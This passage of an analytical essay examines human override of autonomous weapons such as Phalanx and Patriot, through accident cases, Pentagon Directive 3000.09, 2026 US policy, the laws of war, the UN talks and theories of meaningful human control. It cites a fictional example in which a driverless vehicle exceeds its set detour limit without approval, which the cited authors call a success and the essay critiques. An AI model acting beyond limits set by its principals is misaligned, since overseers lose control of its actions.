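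A climb indicator would not have solved the problem of the reassigned number. If Rogers had looked up track 4474, the indicator would have correctly shown the Navy jet descending. A display that kept the old number beside the new one, or warned anyone who looked up the old number that it had been reassigned, would have addressed that error more directly.

The F/A-18 accident calls for a different change. Hawley criticises Patriot's automatic mode for giving operators few chances to influence an engagement. If making a launcher ready and releasing a missile had required separate commands, the officer's order would not have started an attack. However, the extra command would take time that crews may not have against a ballistic missile.

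The Army also tested a larger command post, similar to a warship's combat information centre, to replace the two-person crew that ran engagements from a van. A larger crew can bring in more information, but its members have to share it and agree in time. The *Vincennes* had a full combat information centre, but its crew reinforced one another's mistake.

Training and displays can raise the chance that an operator sees an error and decides in time, but cannot repair a jammed link. In the example above, raising the chance of a timely decision from 0.85 to 0.95 in clear conditions raises the overall chance of success from 81 to 90 per cent. Under jamming, the same ten-point improvement, from 0.50 to 0.60, raises it only from 6 to 7 per cent.

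Some remedies reduce the number of mistakes that operators have to catch. After the loss of the Tornado, the commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and fitting a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. If such measures halved the number of friendly aircraft that the software wrongly selects, from 100 to 50, unstopped attacks in clear conditions would fall from 19 to about 10. Raising the override success rate to 90 per cent would have the same effect. Under jamming, however, halving the software's mistakes would prevent 47 attacks, while faster decisions would prevent only one.

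## What policy and law require of human override

Better training, displays and identification equipment take time and money, and a military can choose to do without them unless rules require them. Such rules vary in strictness. The strictest require a working override, which can still stop an attack when the operator needs it to. Others require an available override, meaning that the weapon must have the controls, whether or not anyone could use them in time. The least strict require only prior judgment, meaning that a person decides beforehand where, when and at what the weapon may fire. Phalanx always has an available override in automatic mode, but the operator no longer has a working one once a supersonic missile is 1.5 kilometres away, less than two seconds from the ship.

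### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the current version of Directive 3000.09, which was first issued in 2012 and contains the Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons. The directive covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator can override, such as Phalanx in automatic mode.

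The central clause requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has never had a clear definition. A commander exercises judgment by deciding when to put a gun in automatic mode, so this clause alone does not require any human judgment after that decision.

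A second clause requires the weapon to complete its engagements within a period, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. Suppose a commander sends an interceptor to pursue drones for ten minutes inside a 5-kilometre circle. After ten minutes it must stop or get operator input, and if jamming has cut its link, it must stop. But if the commander intended it to keep pursuing drones for half an hour, even when jammed, it may continue. The clause holds the weapon to whatever limits the commander intended, and it works only if the weapon can detect that it has reached one.

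Testing has to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. The directive's definition of failure includes jamming, decoys and degraded communications, so testing the stop button only in clear conditions would not be enough. The directive sets no acceptable failure rate, but it makes an official responsible for setting minimum thresholds. A weapon can't meet them simply by holding fire, because the directive says that reducing the risk of mistaken attacks does not mean "never engaging targets". Operators face the same trade-off when deciding whether to veto an attack, since a wrong veto can let a real threat through.

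Two more clauses deal more directly with override. The operator's controls must show clearly what the operator has to do and what the weapon will do, report the system's status, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A display could report status by, for example, warning a crew that its IFF equipment had failed. For weapons that use AI, the department's ethical principles also require the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Both clauses call for an available override but don't specify how quickly it must take effect.

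### The exemption for local defence

Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. An exemption covers supervised autonomous weapons, such as Phalanx, that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships and vehicles, against attacks that are urgent or arrive in large numbers. These weapons must select equipment, not people, as targets, and they still need ordinary testing and a legal review.

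A weapon qualifies as supervised only if its design lets operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". Because it sets a deadline, this condition is the closest the directive comes to requiring a working override. But the directive doesn't define unacceptable damage, so the deadline depends on how one interprets the phrase.

A vehicle protection system that reacts in less than a tenth of a second gives the crew no chance to stop a particular shot. If one mistaken shot beside a crowd is already unacceptable, such a system doesn't meet the definition and would need senior approval. If the crew only has to be able to prevent a series of mistakes, a switch inside the vehicle is enough. The second reading fits the evident purpose of the exemption better, but it makes the deadline for intervening much weaker.

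The exemption also depends on what the weapon is for, not on how it is used each time. A ship's crew may have almost eight minutes to deal with a single propeller-driven drone, so the attack is hardly urgent, but the ship's gun keeps its exemption even if the crew leaves it in automatic mode.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's earlier *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had the same central clause. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, called the 2023 changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the revision was not radical, but thought the policy was an inadequate response to the risks. Several of the changes do affect override.

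| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that the weapon works as expected | To provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Targets of exempt defensive weapons | Anything except people | Equipment |
| What exempt weapons may defend | Crewed bases, and crewed platforms from on board | Also crewed bases and platforms from elsewhere through a network, and uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
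| Lost or degraded link | A specific rule for some weapons on uncrewed platforms | No specific rule |
| Waiver in urgent cases | Could not cover the legal review | The waiver clause has no such exception, but a separate clause still requires the review |

The 2012 rule on lost links applied to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon was on an uncrewed platform and its communications failed or deteriorated, it was not to select and engage new targets by itself, though it could still finish an attack on a target that an operator had already chosen.

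The 2023 text dropped that rule and mentions degraded communications only in its definition of failure. This matters less in practice than it seems to, because the 2012 rule was not an absolute ban. A developer who wanted a drone to search for new targets after losing its link could ask for senior approval. Under the 2023 text, the same drone would normally need senior approval too, because it would have a mode in which it selects its own targets.

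The gap is wider for defensive weapons. The 2023 exemption covers weapons some distance from the base they protect and weapons that protect uncrewed vessels. These depend heavily on a radio link or a network, and there may be nobody close enough to switch them off by hand. In the same revision, the Pentagon dropped its explicit rule on lost links and exempted more weapons that are likely to lose them. The old rule would not have covered a gun that always selects its own targets, but the Pentagon could have extended it.

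Horowitz also acknowledged that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". In urgent cases, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review.

### The memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that.

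It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the clauses above may have changed. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of 30 November sets deadlines for the planned command, which is due to begin operating by October 2027. None of the reported deadlines is for the directive, but this does not show whether the update has been issued. NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex, so some of the new rules may never become public.

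NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system's actions and their results, and can "take corrective action as needed". An operator who switches off a gun after it has hit the wrong aircraft has taken corrective action. On its face, then, the memorandum requires an override to be available but does not necessarily require it to work in time to prevent such a mistake.

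NSPM-11 also requires that no company be able to disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or change it significantly without the government's knowledge and approval. Liang describes the preceding dispute, in which the Pentagon took coercive measures in February and March against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. A supplier's power to switch off a weapon from outside would be a poor override anyway, since the supplier would not know what was flying towards the ship. But NSPM-11 leaves the armed forces to check themselves. Nguyen and Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, discuss a policy that makes the chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for AI.

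Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the short deadline. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, he asked the Pentagon what analysis it had done of the risks to American troops and allies, and warned that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause accidents. His concern is reasonable, since jamming alone can trigger a weapon's fallback behaviour.

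Other documents point towards looser supervision. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine outlines an expected shift from people initiating actions to AI initiating them while people monitor, and suggests that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Phalanx has selected and struck targets by itself since 1980, so the statement can be true only if the official did not count its software as AI or was not referring to defensive guns.

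The Pentagon is also speeding up its reviews of counter-drone weapons. In a memo signed on 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked lawyers to finish a review within ten days of receiving the information they need, and told officials to give interim approval where tests point to a low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days may be enough to check a weapon's design against the law, but it is too short to run the thousands of trials needed to show that an override is highly reliable, so reviewers can use only existing test results.

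### The 2027 defence bill

Congress could turn parts of the policy into law through the annual defence authorization bill. The version that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 goes further than the directive. According to Liang, it would require weapons to let operators supervise them and intervene in or end an engagement, and to have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. Weapons would also have to record how they selected their targets.

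These provisions would legally require that an override be available. They might rule out a drone with no antenna, because nobody could intervene after launch, unless the Pentagon argued that the decision to launch counted as supervision. At least in Liang's summary, they set no time limit for an intervention to take effect, so a gun whose burst ends before anyone can react would probably comply.

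The committee also wants a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This record could be the bill's most useful contribution, because publicly known accidents cannot show how often overrides succeed. The Pentagon's testing office would check that the weapons work against adversaries who adapt, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

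The House of Representatives passed a less detailed version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. It directs the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues but leaves the details to the department, so it does not itself guarantee any override.

Neither version had become law by mid-November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the Senate bill failed in July to get enough votes to begin debate and that committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not pass a compromise before 3 January 2027, both bills expire. The autonomy provisions might still return, because they largely follow a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee after the Democrats' victory in the November elections.

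### British policy

Since 2022 British policy has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American phrase, this can mean that a person approves each target for one weapon and decides whether to switch on automatic mode for another. The policy requires human judgment beforehand, but it requires an override only where someone decides that the context calls for one.

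Britain may be about to loosen this policy, though the evidence is thin. *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, an article on the Russian news site 72news.ru, mentions in a single sentence a Financial Times report that Britain might allow AI to choose targets in war. The article does not establish which weapons the government has in mind, or whether an operator could still veto the choice. The change might be slight for defensive guns, since British doctrine already accepted in 2017 that Phalanx destroys incoming rockets in automatic mode, but it would be much greater for drones that search for vehicles or people.

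### What the law of armed conflict asks

National policy can add to the law of armed conflict but cannot replace it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) sets out that law's main duties. Distinction means telling civilians from combatants and attacking only combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as checking what the target is.

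The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines an attack as violence against the enemy "whether in offence or in defence", so shooting at an incoming missile is an attack. The protocol's detailed rules on precautions apply when fighting may harm civilians on land. For other fighting at sea or in the air, it requires "all reasonable precautions", so the wording that applies to a gun beside an air base differs slightly from the wording for a gun on a destroyer in mid-ocean. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

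These duties protect civilians, so they cover the passengers of an airliner but not the crew of a friendly military jet. A force could comply fully with the law and still shoot down a friendly jet such as a Tornado. Most of the accidents described so far were of that kind, and preventing them is mainly a matter for military policy.

Automatic mode makes proportionality harder to judge because one decision can lead to many shots. Suppose a counter-drone gun near a town has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a bystander each time it fires. If it fires 20 times in a night, the chance that it kills a bystander is about 2 per cent. Lawyers disagree about whether the "attack" is each burst or the whole period after a commander switches the gun on. The first reading leaves each attack unassessed, and the second requires the commander to estimate beforehand how often the gun will fire and who will be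 nearby.

### The duty to cancel

Under the protocol, an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Customary law binds even states that have not ratified the protocol. The Red Cross's 2005 study of that law words the duty slightly differently: each side must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack.

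The duty to stop a mistaken attack is the legal rule that bears most directly on override. An operator who sees that the approaching "missile" is an airliner and has a working stop button must press it. But the rule does not explicitly require anyone to build an override, and it depends on somebody noticing the mistake. An operator with no video may never learn anything that would require the attack to stop, so a weapon that gives its operator less information could seem to create fewer duties. The separate duty to verify the target partly closes this gap, because a commander must do what is feasible to find out what the weapon will hit before using it.

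A lawyer can read the duty to cancel an attack in several ways once cancelling is impossible. On the narrowest reading, the duty ends. Nobody expects a gunner to recall a bullet, and a missile without a data link cannot be recalled either. This reading is harder to accept when the weapon flies for much longer. Very little can change in the second or so that a Phalanx bullet takes to reach its target, but a Harpy drone can search for hours, long enough for a convoy of refugees to enter the area.

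A more convincing reading places the burden on decisions made before the attack. Precautions include the choice of weapon, so a commander who knows that an attack cannot be called off must be surer of what will be in the area until it ends. A commander who cannot be that sure should shorten the search, shrink the area or choose a weapon with a communications link. Unforeseeable jamming may excuse a failure to cancel, but everyday jamming does not, because the commander could have allowed for it.

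The hardest case is a weapon whose designers deliberately left out the control link, as with the Russian Molniya drones that had no control antenna. No rule expressly requires a link, and leaving it out can make a drone more likely to reach a lawful target. But if a military could have kept the link with little disadvantage, and removed it even though civilians were likely to come near the target, it would struggle to claim that it took every feasible precaution. The law would then in effect require an available override for that weapon, though not for a gun that protects a ship from supersonic missiles, where human judgment is feasible only beforehand.

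### The Red Cross's proposed limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to make such limits explicit. Its position, which it set out in May 2021, is to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and those that target people. For all others it proposed restrictions of four kinds:

- on targets, for example only objects that are military by nature
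- on the duration, area and scale of use, so that a person can still make a judgment about a specific attack
- on situations, for example only places where there are no civilians
- on the relation between operator and weapon, to ensure effective supervision and "timely intervention and deactivation"

The word "timely" makes this the only proposal discussed here that clearly calls for a working override. A ship's gun that fires at missiles in the open sea easily meets the first three restrictions, because its target is military, each engagement lasts seconds, and few civilians are usually nearby. It meets the fourth against slow drones but often not against a supersonic missile, and a vehicle protection system can hardly ever meet it for a single shot. If every restriction were a strict condition, some widely accepted defences would be unlawful. The Red Cross presents the restrictions as a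 combination, so tight limits on target and area could make up for weak supervision. States would have to negotiate how far those limits could compensate.

Counter-drone guns near towns meet the Red Cross's restrictions less well. Their targets are military, but civilians live within range of their bullets, so they fail the restriction on situations. There is often enough time to meet the restriction on intervention. Under the Red Cross's approach, this would be a reason to keep requiring the operator's approval.

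### The UN talks

States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 their group of experts agreed that states should, when necessary, limit an autonomous weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its use, and train its operators, all of which involve human judgment before the weapon is used.

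The drafts that the group's chair circulated in 2024 and 2025 went a little further and called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A state could read this as requiring either a working override wherever there is time to use one, or carefully set limits for any weapon whose use it considers urgent. In 2026 the group reached consensus on the elements of a possible agreement, according to Anews, but did not decide whether the agreement should be legally binding.

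That question dominated the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty, and about 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots' as 128 States delay* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled earlier in the week.

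A compromise on regulating autonomous weapons, reached on 21 November, gives experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed negotiations the month before.

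Those states could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. But it would not bind countries that stayed out, and three of the countries most likely to stay out build or use many of these weapons. Within the convention, the experts have until 2028. To settle what an operator must be able to do, they would have to replace "context-appropriate" with a requirement that a navy could test, such as the shortest veto window that counts as supervision or what a weapon must do when its link fails.

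## Whether limits set in advance amount to human control

Negotiators cannot write a testable requirement for operators until they agree on what counts as control. A crew might set a gun's limits carefully, switch it to automatic mode and then have no time to stop a particular shot. People who count this preparation as control would say the crew controlled the shot, but people who want a person to judge each attack would say nobody did.

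### Judging and stopping each attack

Article 36 set three conditions for control in 2013, as Horowitz and Scharre report in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). The people who plan and carry out an attack must have adequate information about the target area, the weapon's effects and why the system suggested an object as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people involved must be accountable for the outcome.

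The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who campaign for limits on armed robots, went further in 2014. It wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate about the target, and a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly. Bode and Watts also want operators to be able to abort an attack, and they want international law to include their conditions for an operator's understanding.

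When Phalanx is used against a supersonic missile, it fails the committee's test because nobody can deliberate in the few seconds available. It passes Article 36's test only if "the attack" means the whole period in automatic mode, which a person starts, rather than each burst of fire.

Horowitz and Scharre object that the committee's standard would outlaw weapons as old as the sling. Soldiers using catapults never had full awareness of the target area and could not call back a rock after launching it. They add that at least 30 countries have supervised defensive weapons, which have existed for decades with little dispute about their legality.

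The comparison with a rock is only half right. The thrower cannot stop the rock but has already chosen its target, whereas an operator who puts Phalanx in automatic mode has not seen the object it will fire at, which may still be hundreds of kilometres away. There is ample precedent for using force that nobody can recall, but much less for leaving the choice of target until after the last human decision. The closest precedent is the mine, and most states have joined a ban on anti-personnel mines.

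According to Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an expert archer who waits for the wind to drop controls the shot, but that control also depends on how long the arrow flies and what might change before it lands. By that reasoning, the relevant time for Phalanx is the hour or more since the operator switched on automatic mode, rather than the second or so a bullet spends in the air.

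### Deciding beforehand

Horowitz and Scharre define control mainly in terms of preparation. People must consciously decide to use the weapon and know enough about it, the target and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful. Designers must test the weapon, and armed forces must train its operators. The definition does not require anyone to be able to abort or retarget a weapon after launch.

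But their explanation of why existing defensive weapons are under control includes the rules of engagement, the decision to switch the weapon on, and live supervision by someone who can switch it off. When a missile arrives too fast for supervision to work, only the rules and the decision remain.

Horowitz and Scharre also identify a disagreement about the purpose of human control. Some people see it as a way of complying with the law of armed conflict, so for them limits are good enough if they reliably lead to lawful attacks. Others see it as a separate duty that would apply even to a weapon that never had an accident or made an unlawful attack.

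Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders prepare "advance control directives", modelled on the medical documents in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide. Before a mission, a commander, lawyers and technical experts would slow a fast engagement down in simulation and work through each decision. They would then write down what the weapon may do, in which conditions, and who is responsible for what, so that nobody has to make these decisions at the speed of a real engagement.

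Devitt acknowledges that medical directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change quickly. The reply is that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it will keep following its instructions. This is convincing for a ship's gun, which faces a small range of situations. It is less convincing when the surroundings change, because the machine may then be following outdated instructions.

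*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws instead on the military practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them work out how. In its fictional example, a driverless vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to report back if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour while it is under way. Hepworth and colleagues treat the episode as a success because the vehicle served the commander's larger purpose.

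The example does not transfer well to weapons. In the example, the commander could still have ordered the vehicle back. If an interceptor followed a drone out of its engagement zone and hit a helicopter, approval or refusal would come too late. A commander's wider purpose can be a reason for a weapon to hold fire inside its limits, but it should not permit the weapon to fire outside them.

In *The End of the Loop*, US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon should stop asking whether a person is in the loop and instead establish control at several stages of a weapon's development and use. He uses the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if the loop means driving the car, but only on it if the loop means keeping the right speed and distance. Similarly, an operator who switches on Phalanx is in the loop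 for the whole watch but on the loop for each burst.

### Matching control to the weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, reject a single standard for all weapons. They consider the Dutch government's approach, which locates control in the planning of an attack, too permissive when civilians are nearby. They also consider it too strict to apply the same rules to a missile defence as to a weapon that searches for targets in a town. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the group behind the strict 2014 standard, published their report, which proposes a more flexible one.

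Their proposal requires human control to prevent unlawful attacks when the weapon fails, ensure that someone is accountable, and leave decisions about people's lives and property to a moral agent. By default, a person would choose every target, if necessary from a list that software suggests. States could agree on exceptions, written as if-then rules about what a weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. A weapon's ability to search for long periods, learn or fly in a swarm would be a reason for more control.

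Amoroso and Tamburrini would make an exception for weapons that defend crewed sites or vehicles, such as Phalanx and Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets. These could select targets and fire by themselves if a supervisor kept the power to veto. Both writers rule out weapons that select targets and fire without a supervisor.

This proposal is easier for states to accept because they could keep their existing guns, but a veto has no effect on a vehicle protection system that reacts in a tenth of a second, so the system is effectively unsupervised. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* observes that involving a person does not guarantee effective control over a system that far outpaces human abilities. If such a defence is still acceptable, it must be because of its limits and its targets, not the veto.

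### Whether the weapon responds to the right reasons

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers a way to judge those limits. Its theory, developed from the philosophical debate about free will, has two conditions, tracking and tracing.

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human reasons, even if no one is steering it. According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, its behaviour must change along with the reasons and intentions of the people in charge. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have a proper moral understanding of what it does, according to *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, a study of physicians' attitudes to AI. Neither condition requires a stop button, so limits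 set in advance could in principle meet both.

A missile and a friendly jet flying the same path at the same speed would test tracking. The crew has an overwhelming reason not to fire on the jet, but Phalanx has no IFF and treats both alike. It responds to speed and course, which usually, but not always, match the crew's reasons. This rarely matters on an empty sea, because few things other than missiles fly fast and low towards a warship.

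A weapon can also track the right reasons without anyone aboard understanding how. The Aegis operators whom Montgomery interviewed distrusted automatic firing partly because they did not understand how the rules interacted. An engineer at the manufacturer might understand them, which would arguably satisfy the tracing condition, but would not know where the ship is or what is flying nearby. Tracing is therefore a useful safeguard only if the person who sets the limits or switches on the weapon has the necessary understanding.

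### The argument for advance control

The case for treating limits as control rests on four premises:

1. A person controls an attack if it carries out that person's informed intention.
2. A commander can form such an intention about a whole class of attacks beforehand.
3. The limits express that intention in terms the weapon can measure.
4. The weapon fires only within the limits.

If all four are true, the commander controls every shot, including those that nobody had time to stop.

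Campaigners who want a person to judge each attack do not accept that carrying out an intention is enough, and better engineering cannot answer that objection. The idea that a commander can intend a class of attacks is easier to accept. "Shoot down any missile that comes at this ship tonight" is a clear intention, but "Attack anything hostile in this district" leaves the difficult judgement to software.

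Expressing an intention in measurable terms is harder. A crew intends to hit missiles and spare friendly jets, but the gun measures speed, course and range. The jet in the earlier frigate example met all seven conditions for firing, even though every sensor on the ship was working.

A weapon cannot be relied on to fire only within its limits if it cannot reliably detect whether it is within them. Jamming does not affect a clock or a physical stop on the mount, but a misaligned radar can show an aircraft on the wrong side of a corridor's edge. Recognition software can also misidentify an object with high confidence, as in Devitt's example of a cardboard decoy classified as an enemy truck.

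When identification fails, the weapon's response depends on how the commander worded the limit. "Fire unless the aircraft is identified as friendly" and "fire only if the aircraft is identified as hostile" have the same effect if every identification succeeds. If identification fails, the first rule lets the weapon fire on any friendly aircraft that meets the other conditions, while the second stops it from firing even on incoming missiles. A commander has to choose between these rules to decide what the weapon should do when a target's identity is uncertain.

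Devitt's earlier work suggests that an attack drone may have to withdraw if it normally combines its camera with an operator's view and outside intelligence, and jamming leaves only the camera. The camera alone may not give it sufficient grounds to attack. This approach suits a ship's gun less well, because the crew could be killed if the gun holds fire.

### A gun at sea, a gun near an airport and an interceptor over a city

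The same kind of limit can provide real control in one place and very little in another.

| | Ship gun at sea | Same gun near an airport | Interceptor over a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits that survive sensor failure | Mount stops, clock | Mount stops, clock | Clock |
| Limits that may fail | Range, speed, course | Range, speed, course, corridor, identification | Map boundary, recognition by camera |
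| Time to judge a target | Seconds for a missile | Seconds for a missile, minutes for a slow drone | Often minutes, if the link works |

At sea, limits set in advance can keep a weapon's fire close to what the crew intends. Phalanx fires at objects within about 1.5 kilometres, an area of 7 square kilometres, and the crew can usually know which friendly aircraft will enter it. If the radar fails completely, the gun doesn't fire, which endangers the ship but not passing aircraft. False tracks and decoys can still draw fire, so the crew has to keep other ships out of the path of stray bullets. With those precautions, the crew can reasonably be said to control a shot it had no time to veto. The crew loses that control if it launches a helicopter and forgets to take the gun out of automatic mode.

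Near an airport, a minimum target speed high enough to stop the gun from engaging landing airliners, which fly at about 70 metres a second, also stops it from engaging propeller-driven attack drones. If the crew lowers the minimum to hit drones, the airliners' safety depends on corridors and identification. An alignment error of 10 degrees would make an airliner 1.5 kilometres away appear about 260 metres from its true position, so an airliner in the middle of a 500-metre-wide corridor could appear to be outside it.

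Because drones are slow, the crew can do better by leaving the gun in automatic mode against fast objects and approving each shot at slow ones, if the system allows both settings at once.

An interceptor over a city needs working sensors to stay within almost any limit set in advance. If it loses satellite navigation, it may be unable to determine whether it is still inside its engagement zone, and in haze its software may misclassify a helicopter as a drone. A three-minute time limit would still work, but an interceptor flying at 125 metres a second covers 22.5 kilometres in that time, enough to cross many cities.

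If a person approves a particular drone as the target before the link fails, that approval provides the control, as it does for an ordinary missile. If the interceptor selects its own targets, limits set in advance amount to control only if the interceptor breaks off its attack when it can no longer check its position or reliably recognise a drone. Closing the airspace to other aircraft would make conditions more like those at sea, although debris would still fall on the city.

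### Has air defence lowered the standard?

Bode and Watts would be reluctant to accept even the gun at sea as a model. They call human control over air defence "meaningless" in two senses. In some engagements, operators' control has little significance because they cannot deliberate. Control has also lost meaning over time, as designers gave more tasks to software and left operators with a role that is minimal but impossibly complex.

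They argue that decades of this practice have created an unspoken norm that a reduced human role is acceptable. Diplomats could therefore agree on a high standard of control while armed forces continued to follow a lower one.

One reply is that states tolerate these weapons because they mostly fire at missiles, which have nobody aboard. Accepting Phalanx therefore does not imply accepting a drone that hunts for vehicles. This argument works well for close-in guns but less well for Patriot and other missile systems that also shoot at crewed aircraft. The failures that Bode and Watts examine are the Patriot accidents and the destruction of three airliners: Iran Air flight 655, Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 and Malaysia Airlines flight 17, which a missile brought down over Ukraine in 2014.

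Horowitz and Scharre's reasoning partly supports the claim about norms. They reject definitions of control that would rule out weapons already in uncontroversial use, so existing practice helps set their standard. The Pentagon's 2023 decision to extend its exemption to weapons defending uncrewed vessels is also consistent with the claim. Hepworth and colleagues note that the UN expert group has moved away from the phrase "meaningful human control", but this does not show that air defence caused the change.

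Amoroso and Tamburrini accept Phalanx but demand that people choose the targets of most other weapons, so accepting one automatic weapon need not lower the standard of human control for all. Bode and Watts make a good case that the standard has fallen within air defence, but the evidence that this has lowered it elsewhere is weaker.

### When human intervention costs lives

When most targets are real missiles, wrong vetoes can cause more deaths than correct vetoes prevent. This is a strong argument against requiring approval for every shot, but a weaker one against a stop button, which does harm only if someone presses it wrongly.

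The danger that operators will wrongly veto an engagement also does not prove that limits set in advance are adequate. Removing the operator would prevent wrong vetoes, but the gun would still fire at any friendly jet that met its firing criteria.

Devitt's 2021 chapter also raises the possibility of a weapon that aborts by itself. If a child walked into a building after launch, the weapon might detect the child and turn away faster than a person could order it to. This could save lives that neither an operator nor a limit fixed before launch would save. But the weapon would need good sensors, and an enemy who learned what made it abort could imitate that trigger.

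Amoroso and Tamburrini demand that a moral agent decide about people's lives, and counting deaths cannot settle whether they are right. Their demand has little force when a gun fires at a missile over an empty sea, but much more when a drone searches for occupied vehicles, even if the drone makes fewer mistakes than a soldier would.

### Responsibility when the veto could not have worked

After a mistaken shot, the operator who had the veto is easy to blame. Devitt calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. To be morally responsible, a person needs freedom to decide, knowledge of the situation and the ability to act. An operator with a false track on the screen and less than two seconds to respond lacks both the knowledge and the ability.

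Scholars disagree about whether someone else is responsible. Hepworth and colleagues argue that somebody always is, because a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's use. Amoroso and Tamburrini expect many people in that chain to have a defence, such as having played only a small part or having been unable to predict what the weapon would do. A court may then be unable to establish the intent, knowledge or recklessness needed for a criminal conviction. Both positions can be correct, because identifying who made a decision does not prove that the person was at fault.

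Horowitz and Scharre cite the 2003 Patriot accidents as a real example of this accountability gap. The people who set the classification criteria, equipped the battery and planned the training had far more time to think than the crew that shot down the Tornado. US Central Command cleared that crew of negligence, but that does not settle whether the people who made the earlier decisions were at fault.

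If limits set in advance amount to control, responsibility should move to the people who set them. A commander cannot claim to control a shot through the limits and then blame an operator who had no time to stop it. Devitt's directive would record beforehand which functions the manufacturer is responsible for and which the commander is. It could also list the target speeds and distances at which the veto no longer works. But Devitt says a commander who received only partial information cannot be fully responsible for signing the directive, so whoever withheld the rest should share the blame.
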